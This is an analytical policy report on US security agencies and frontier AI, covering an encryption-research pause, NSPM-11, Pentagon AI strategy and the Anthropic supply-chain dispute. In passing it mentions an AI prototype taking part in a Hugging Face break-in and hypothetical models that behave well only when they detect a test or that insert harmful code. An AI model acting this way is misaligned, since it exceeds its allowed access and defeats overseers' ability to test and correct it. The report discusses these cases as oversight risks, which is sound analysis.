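Neither the government nor the companies have named an algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST chose because they should withstand a future quantum computer. The companies also wrote that these standards rest on different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods, which computers use to agree on a secret key over an open network and to prove who they are.

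A more specific clue is that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators of classified and military systems to look for several older methods, including most elliptic curves smaller than P-384. In elliptic-curve encryption, a computer starts from a publicly known point P on a curve, picks a secret number k, then calculates and publishes another point, Q = kP. Calculating Q from k is easy, but finding k from Q is extremely hard. On a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known attack for an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could complete.

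In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that these 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, noticed that the NSA had accepted P-384 and the older RSA method as temporary substitutes but left out P-256 and a related family of curves, both common on the internet. He also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers, since the government announced no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

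Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. Matishak and Martin add that the NSA did not describe the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems. Hurst's point considerably weakens the inference from the list to a new attack, but it does not explain why the agency was suddenly in a hurry.

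Soghoian (2026) collected several other clues, all second-hand, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

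These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Cryptographers call a method broken once someone finds an attack clearly faster than the best one previously known. An attack on P-256 that took 2^100 steps would need about 270 million times less work than the best known attack, and specialists would abandon the curve even though hardly anyone would have the resources to carry the attack out. A weakness roughly like this would fit both the urgent advice and the official assurance that no widespread threat exists yet. The 256-bit curves are only the best public guess at where the weakness lies.

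### Did the pause make sense?

The case for a pause is that each further step towards a working attack creates something worth stealing, and the companies mostly guard their own secrets. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

A pause of two or three months covers only a small part of the schedules for moving to post-quantum encryption. In June, Trump had ordered organisations to move their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. A pause could still help if officials used it to issue the warning and get the work started, but keeping it in place until everyone is safe would take years.

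Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks that holding models back cannot work. He told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source in Geo News said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, rivals might soon find the same weaknesses, while defenders would know less about how serious those weaknesses are and which systems to replace first.

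The sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed for future work:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The clearance rule could shut out many of the foreign researchers at American companies. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

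### The cases side by side

| What the government held back | Trigger | Who acted | Tool | Main risk | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Commerce Department | Export licence requirement | Misuse and foreign access | From 12 June; public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June |
| Full release of GPT-5.6 | Concerns about its capabilities | US officials | Request | Probably misuse | From late June; end date unclear |
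| Wider access to Mythos-class models | Unclear | US officials, reportedly | Request | Unclear | Some part of the summer |
| Research on breaking encryption | Companies' reports of rapid progress | The NSA, according to Reuters; the administration, according to VandeHei | Request | Theft by China and attacks on encryption | Since October at Anthropic and November at Google; continuing on 6 December |

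The unnamed models that VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back may be additional cases. They may also be the ones in the table, since Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 would already make three.

No row lists loss of control as the main risk. The clearest warning of that kind in 2026 was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, after the action against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6. The encryption pause came later, but it was a response to mathematical results that the companies had reported themselves. Its reported motive was to keep the work away from China. The pause might also reduce the danger from an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, since such a system would be more dangerous if it could break encryption.

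These cases do not show that officials ignore loss of control, because an intervention over it could easily stay secret. The public learned about the Anthropic shutdown because customers suddenly lost a product, and about the encryption research because the government had to tell people to replace their encryption. If the NSA found troubling behaviour in an unreleased model and persuaded its developer to keep testing, there would be no outage and no need for a public warning. The lack of known examples is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none. The known cases also come from about six months under one administration and involve only three companies.

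These cases are better evidence of what officials can do with their existing powers. Officials used a law written for foreign trade to remove a model from the market within hours, although the legal basis was doubtful. The encryption pause is the only known case in which the government affected research inside the companies, where the Hugging Face incident began, and it apparently did so by asking.

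## Where do the priorities of security agencies differ from AI safety?

Security agencies and AI safety researchers want many of the same things, including models that cannot be stolen and systems that do what their operators intend. They differ most over how fast to deploy new models, who can switch a model off, and who finds out when one fails. In 2026 the administration set out its priorities in a presidential memorandum and a Pentagon strategy. In both documents it told the agencies to get the newest models quickly, and it did not ask them to consider whether companies are building such models too fast.

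### The June memorandum

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after his executive order on covered frontier models. The order deals with models that companies are about to release, while the memorandum deals with AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. The memorandum's stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

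Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several companies. They must also test the systems they adopt and make sure those systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The same passage on assurance also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that their people depend on. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, even where it is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Most observers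 saw these rules as a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

Commentators disagreed about which way the memorandum moved policy, and they compared it with different earlier policies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared it with Trump's own 2025 policy, which was to clear away regulation and win a race with China, and saw its testing requirements as a sign of a more careful administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared it with the Biden memorandum it replaced, which required agencies to complete several layers of review before they used a system, and described a decisive shift towards putting adoption first.

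A framework published with Biden's memorandum prohibited some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum has no equivalent. Trump also ordered a separate policy on AI governance and a classified annex, so some of the missing detail may be in those documents.

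### "Speed wins"

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wanted the department to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. One project would give all three million civilian and military staff access to leading models. Another would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

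Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant models that refuse lawful military requests as much as models that pursue goals of their own. His judgement is much easier to defend for an assistant that summarises supply reports, where a clerk can catch mistakes with little effort, than for an agent that helps to choose targets. The strategy does not distinguish between these uses.

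He also called for a "wartime approach to blockers", in a list that includes testing and certification. He more likely meant that testing was itself an obstacle, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but the sentence could also mean that the department should remove obstacles to testing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can now waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

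Officials report each month how fast the main projects deploy AI, as Hegseth asked. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him promising that these measures would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department". The strategy also requires measures of how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help missions. It does not require a count of failures or near misses, so a project that delivered a flawed system on time could look successful until the flaw spoiled a mission.

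### Autonomous weapons and the testing office

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the revised version, senior officials review such a weapon before it is developed and again before it is used, though the department can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

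Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The government had still not published a new version late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on Washington Post coverage. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's organisers aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027, and that they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

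Frontier models are more likely to read intelligence and propose targets for other systems or people to strike than to run on drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revised directive should treat this targeting software as a weapon system itself. If the directive leaves it out, the most capable models could influence who gets killed without going through the reviews that a much simpler drone must pass.

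American diplomats, meanwhile, were weakening similar rules abroad. In September, at UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep wording that would require these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, reported that on the final day the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of requirements for predictability, reliability and human review of targets before a strike.

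Trump had demanded reliable systems from his own agencies only three months earlier. That demand is consistent with Washington's objection if Washington was objecting to other countries setting the standard. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that both the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, although the text was non-binding. But an American guideline doesn't make Russian weapons more reliable, and safety depends on the reliability of both countries' weapons.

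Independent testing at home has also shrunk. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, separately from the officials who run the programmes. In May 2025 it had 94 employees, 82 of them civilians, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to a memo quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

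The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. The jobs lost included those of staff who assessed individual programmes. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts might get weapons into service sooner, but feared the loss of independent oversight.

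Hegseth's stated reasons applied to weapons in general, so the cuts are not evidence that he is particularly hostile to testing AI. Trump's memorandum also calls for some new testing capacity, including an AI test range and standard test methods. But the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence are to write those methods with the Secretary of War, and all three must also speed up adoption.

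### The goals compared, risk by risk

| Risk | How security and safety goals compare | Text or conduct that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | Agree | The White House told agencies to help willing companies with data centre security, staff vetting and defence against distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) |
| Cyber and biological misuse by adversaries | Agree on the aim, differ in weight | Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold by cyber capabilities alone, and the published text of NSPM-11 does not mention biological weapons |
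| Accidents in military use | Differ in weight | NSPM-11 requires testing, but the Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days, and the GAO found less capacity for independent oversight |
| Loss of control | Agree on systems in use, differ in weight | NSPM-11 requires controllable systems, while Hegseth ranked "imperfect alignment" below the risk of moving too slowly |
| Abuse of AI by the state itself | Conflict over safeguards | NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance, but replaced a policy that, as EPIC notes, had a list of prohibited uses |
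| Racing between countries | Mostly conflict | The Department of War calls military AI a race; the pause in encryption research is an exception |

Security agencies and AI safety researchers agree more on cyber defence than on cyber attack. Both want to stop a hostile government from using AI to break into a power company. But the NSA also has a use for that ability, as its experiments with Mythos on rivals' networks showed. An intelligence agency would rather be the only one with the ability than have it removed from a model entirely, as a safety researcher might want.

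Abuse by the state is the one risk in the table where the agencies are also the possible culprits. The ban on unlawful surveillance is clear enough, but Small Wars Journal found no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce it. The ban also would not cover a surveillance programme that was harmful but lawful. Better control of AI doesn't reduce this risk, because a model that follows its commander's instructions perfectly will also follow bad ones.

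The American and Chinese militaries can each reasonably see the other's haste as a reason to race. NSPM-11 requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, which could ease that pressure. If officials learned that China was further behind than they had feared, the United States could take more time, but they might instead learn that China was closer.

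### Fast adoption and time to test

Companies test their models for the customers they expect, most of whom will never use a model to interpret radar data or run it on a classified network. The Pentagon therefore has to do much of its own testing, and under Hegseth's target it has 30 days from a model's public release to do it.

The schedule may be less tight than it looks for covered frontier models. Military testers could start early, during the early access that Executive Order 14409 provides for, if the developer agreed. The department could also begin with low-risk office work and add the dangerous uses later. But the order's classified benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model's score is of little use for predicting how often the model will misread a satellite photograph.

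Rare failures take many trials to find. If a system makes a lethal mistake once in every 1,000 uses on average, and trials are independent, the chance that it gets through 3,000 trials without a mistake is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. Testers would therefore need roughly 3,000 clean trials to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. Computers can run that many trials of a text task in an afternoon, but testing a drone that many times over real terrain in bad weather could take months.

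A major update can change a model's behaviour enough that testers have to start again, and Hegseth wants rapid updates throughout the force. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield, but an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

Hegseth would answer that delay also kills people, because soldiers may die if a rival's AI finds targets faster while a better American system is still in the laboratory. He could be right about a particular weapon in a particular war, but his strategy treats this as a general rule. Officials cannot know whether he is right about a given system until someone has tested it enough to estimate how often it fails.

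### Guaranteed availability and the power to withdraw

If a developer discovers that a model sometimes inserts harmful code into software, it can take the model offline for ordinary customers within hours. NSPM-11 prohibits the developer from doing this to a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, so the developer would have to report the flaw and wait for an official's decision.

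The military has good reason not to want companies to be able to switch off its systems remotely. A company could do so in the middle of a rescue, by mistake or under outside pressure, and hackers who broke into the company might be able to do the same. Parts of the NSA had a sudden outage a week after Trump signed the memorandum, although the Commerce Department's restriction on Mythos 5 caused that one.

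The agency that relies on a faulty model, rather than the developer that built it, then decides whether to withdraw it. The developer probably understands the flaw better, but the agency knows what would happen if the system stopped, which the developer may not have clearance to learn. Problems are most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. A developer might withdraw a commercial model as a precaution after noticing something odd in its tests, whereas a commander who needs the system that night may ask for proof.

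The rule on ending contracts could add to the pressure. It applies to a pattern of conduct, so a single withdrawal for safety reasons would probably not trigger it. But a company that had already annoyed the Pentagon might be less sure of that and hesitate to raise a second problem.

NSPM-11 also offers a partial remedy by requiring agencies to buy from several companies, mainly so that none becomes indispensable. This makes it easier to stop using a faulty model, if a replacement is ready and does not share the fault. Agencies could also agree with developers in advance on which kinds of flaw would let a developer suspend a system immediately, and what operators would use instead. The memorandum does not forbid such an agreement, since the government would have approved it.

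### Secrecy and shared knowledge of failures

Frontier companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a failure in one model often suggests that others could fail the same way. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in gave every other developer a reason to check its own test environments. If a similar break-in had happened on a classified network, outsiders might never have heard of it.

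Security agencies have their own reason to keep AI failures secret, because enemies could exploit them. Suppose a paint pattern makes a targeting system mistake a tank for a bus. Publishing this would help other developers fix their systems, but it would also let enemies disguise their tanks until the repair was finished. The argument for secrecy is weaker for failures that no enemy could trigger, such as a model that starts deleting files during a long task.

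The Pentagon has tended to withhold more than such details. After Directive 3000.09 was revised in 2023, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through its reviews, or even which would go through them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Legislators have since drafted a provision that would require the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Part of that notice could be classified.

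Under NSPM-11, agencies are to share threat intelligence with willing companies and run joint exercises in which they attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Officials may also publish the new test methods "where appropriate". But the memorandum does not instruct agencies to pass on lessons from accidents. Although it defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, the term appears nowhere else in the published text. The classified annex may address incident response, but university researchers and small developers would not be able to read it.

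### Does a military need safe AI more than anyone?

Defenders of the agencies can reply that most of this contrast is false. A weapon that misinterprets an instruction may kill the soldiers standing next to it, which is far worse than a shopping assistant ordering the wrong product, and commanders have to answer for the result. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, makes a version of this case in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards, so that agencies would test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts whether this administration will follow its own rules.

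The memorandum's definitions support this reply. A system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it keeps performing under varied ones, including conditions it was not designed for. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when necessary. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what safety researchers mean by alignment. Agencies must also prioritize research on all four properties. If the Pentagon paid for a dependable way to steer a frontier model, civilian developers could probably use it too.

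But each definition describes a property of a system that already exists, and the requirements apply only to systems the agencies adopt. No agency had adopted the OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the assurance rules would not have applied to it. The rules also don't cover how a developer uses its newest model to build the next one, or how long it should study a model before training a more powerful successor.

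Monitoring and correction depend on the operator recognising that something is wrong. A more capable model might behave well whenever it detected a test, or make errors too subtle for its operators to notice. An agency could then run every check it knew, conclude that the system was controllable, and be mistaken. Slower development would give researchers time to invent better checks, which a requirement placed on the finished system cannot do.

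NSPM-11 addresses the pace of development in one sentence, in which Trump commits his administration to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". Officials can still favour delay, as they reportedly did with research on breaking encryption because they feared that China would steal the results. But the memorandum does not direct NSA staff to try to delay a training run because the developer does not understand its own model.

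## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This is the clearest known case of a security agency penalising an AI developer that would not give up a safety restriction. But the dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast anyone should build it.

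### From contract talks to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the military asked Claude.

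In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

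Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

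### What the label means for customers

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials exclude a supplier whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, which Congress drafted in 2010 when it feared that the global electronics trade had left military networks open to attack, covers sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. The newer law, from 2018, covers a risk from "any person". Officials have more typically given the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

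The label ends the Pentagon's own purchases and prevents contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Contractors can still use it in work for other customers. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for it.

Many customers reacted before they knew how far the rule would reach. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Even the narrower rule is awkward for a company that uses Claude as its coding assistant for all its clients. The company would have to keep Claude out of anything that ended up in a military product, and might find it easier to drop Claude altogether.

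Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already suspended the measures by then.

### The Pentagon's argument

Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts determine what the law allows, but no one elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, so its objection was largely to needing a supplier's permission.

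As an example, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot spend ten minutes on the phone. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

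Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders face too much uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This concern is reasonable, because a military that builds its plans around a model needs to know before a war starts how it can use that model.

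The Pentagon's technical argument was weaker. In the four-page memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the military has it, that the model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin noted that many other software suppliers could try the same.

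Two judges in Anthropic's other case took the problem of hidden behaviour more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a frontier model, so users have to trust any developer to some extent, including those the Pentagon prefers.

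### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, given the harm a mistake could do. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the military's expertise. A better model or more convincing tests might resolve this objection.

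Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, US agencies can buy some records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of them, which gave people some privacy in practice. An agency could use a model to combine those records with others and profile everyone in a city, perhaps legally. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would offer little protection against that.

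The Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress should fix gaps in surveillance law, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute. But Anthropic could still decline to sell a product for surveillance. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In March, Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Ending the contract would have removed Anthropic's supposed veto without a government-wide ban or a label meant for saboteurs.

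### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for challenges.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
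| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently blocked the designation under the older law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Lin found in August that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened the designation only after the dispute reached the press, and that Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. Officials had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had not provided the legally required explanation of why milder measures would fail. MeriTalk noted that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

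The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

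The difference between the two laws explains part of this conflict, because an American company is easier to describe as "any person" than as an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, while Katsas found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

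On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements suggest that lawmakers had other threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

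The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the full court intervenes. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic might not get that business back even if it wins in court.

### Other companies and the NSA

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to, because Amodei was describing a competitor's contract on the day he lost his own. But in January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language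 into every contract for AI services, which makes it hard for other companies to insist on binding limits like Anthropic's. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The government also kept working with the company it had labelled a risk. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed possibly collaborating on Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly starting to use the model. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government might answer that using a risky supplier's model to test networks is different from putting it inside weapons systems, but its lawyers gave the court no evidence for that distinction.

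Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in late June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Michael had warned that Anthropic might cut off national security users, but this loss probably resulted from the government's own action. The most likely cause was the Commerce Department's export restriction, though the supply-chain dispute may have contributed.

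### When the regulator is also a customer

The Pentagon has operations of its own to protect from AI companies' safety restrictions, unlike a regulator that buys nothing from them. It could also impose penalties that an ordinary customer could not, including a label that frightened businesses with no military work. Hegseth is also in charge of the NSA, whose director determines which models are covered frontier models. A developer negotiating limits on military use therefore has to consider that the same department may soon examine its next model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has let the dispute affect its technical judgements, but a developer might give way on those limits even if the agency does nothing.

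Anthropic did not give way. It had wealthy investors and many commercial customers, and Judge Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. A small company that earned most of its money from defence work might not have survived long enough to win. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way without any prior findings or process.

The case is much weaker evidence about pacing. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on an existing model, and neither side proposed delaying training or release. Officials who resent a supplier's limits on their own operations may still be willing to hold back a model they consider dangerous, as the reported request to pause encryption research suggests. The dispute also doesn't show how a department that wants the latest models within 30 days would react to a company that slowed down for safety reasons, though it would probably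 be annoyed.

Personal and political hostility may also explain some of the severity. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media, as Rasser recounts. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. Other officials with the same legal powers might simply have let the contract end.

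But hostility cannot explain the demand itself, because Hegseth's rule on lawful use applied to every AI supplier, including those he liked. In June, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 also gave the national security agencies contract rules against companies that restrict or withdraw their models. A friendlier administration might punish a refusal less harshly, but its officials would still have to make the same demand unless it changed those policies.

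## Why might an agency with two missions neglect one of them?

An agency has a dual mandate if the law requires it both to promote or use a technology and to regulate it. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, must encourage civil aviation and also keep it safe. Such an agency may neglect safety even if its staff care about it, because the politicians who oversee it can more easily see and reward progress on the other mission. It may also do its safety work diligently and still reject a slowdown, because it puts a high value on what would be lost. The evidence only partly fits this theory, because US agencies that combine regulation with other work do somewhat worse on average at both, rather than at just one.

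### Dividing effort between two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure some better than others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test leaves out. A fixed salary might produce better teaching than a bonus for high scores.

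In government, the president and Congress are the employer and the agency is the worker. Its rewards are budgets, promotions and praise. Suppose an agency puts effort e1 into capability (getting powerful AI models and using them) and effort e2 into safety. It earns a reward of a1 for each unit of capability effort and a2 for each unit of safety effort. In a simplified version of the model, the total cost of its effort is

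½e1² + ½e2² + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each extra unit of work on a task harder than the one before. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks affect each other. Work on one task makes the other harder if k is positive, perhaps because the same few experts have to do both, and easier if k is negative.

The agency adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. For capability this happens when a1 = e1 + k·e2, and for safety when a2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving the two equations together gives

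e1 = (a1 − k·a2) / (1 − k²)

e2 = (a2 − k·a1) / (1 − k²)

The capability reward has a minus sign in the safety formula when k is positive. The following results use invented numbers, with a safety reward of 0.6 throughout.

| Arrangement | k | Capability reward | Capability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One agency, higher capability reward | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |
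| Two agencies with one task each | None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
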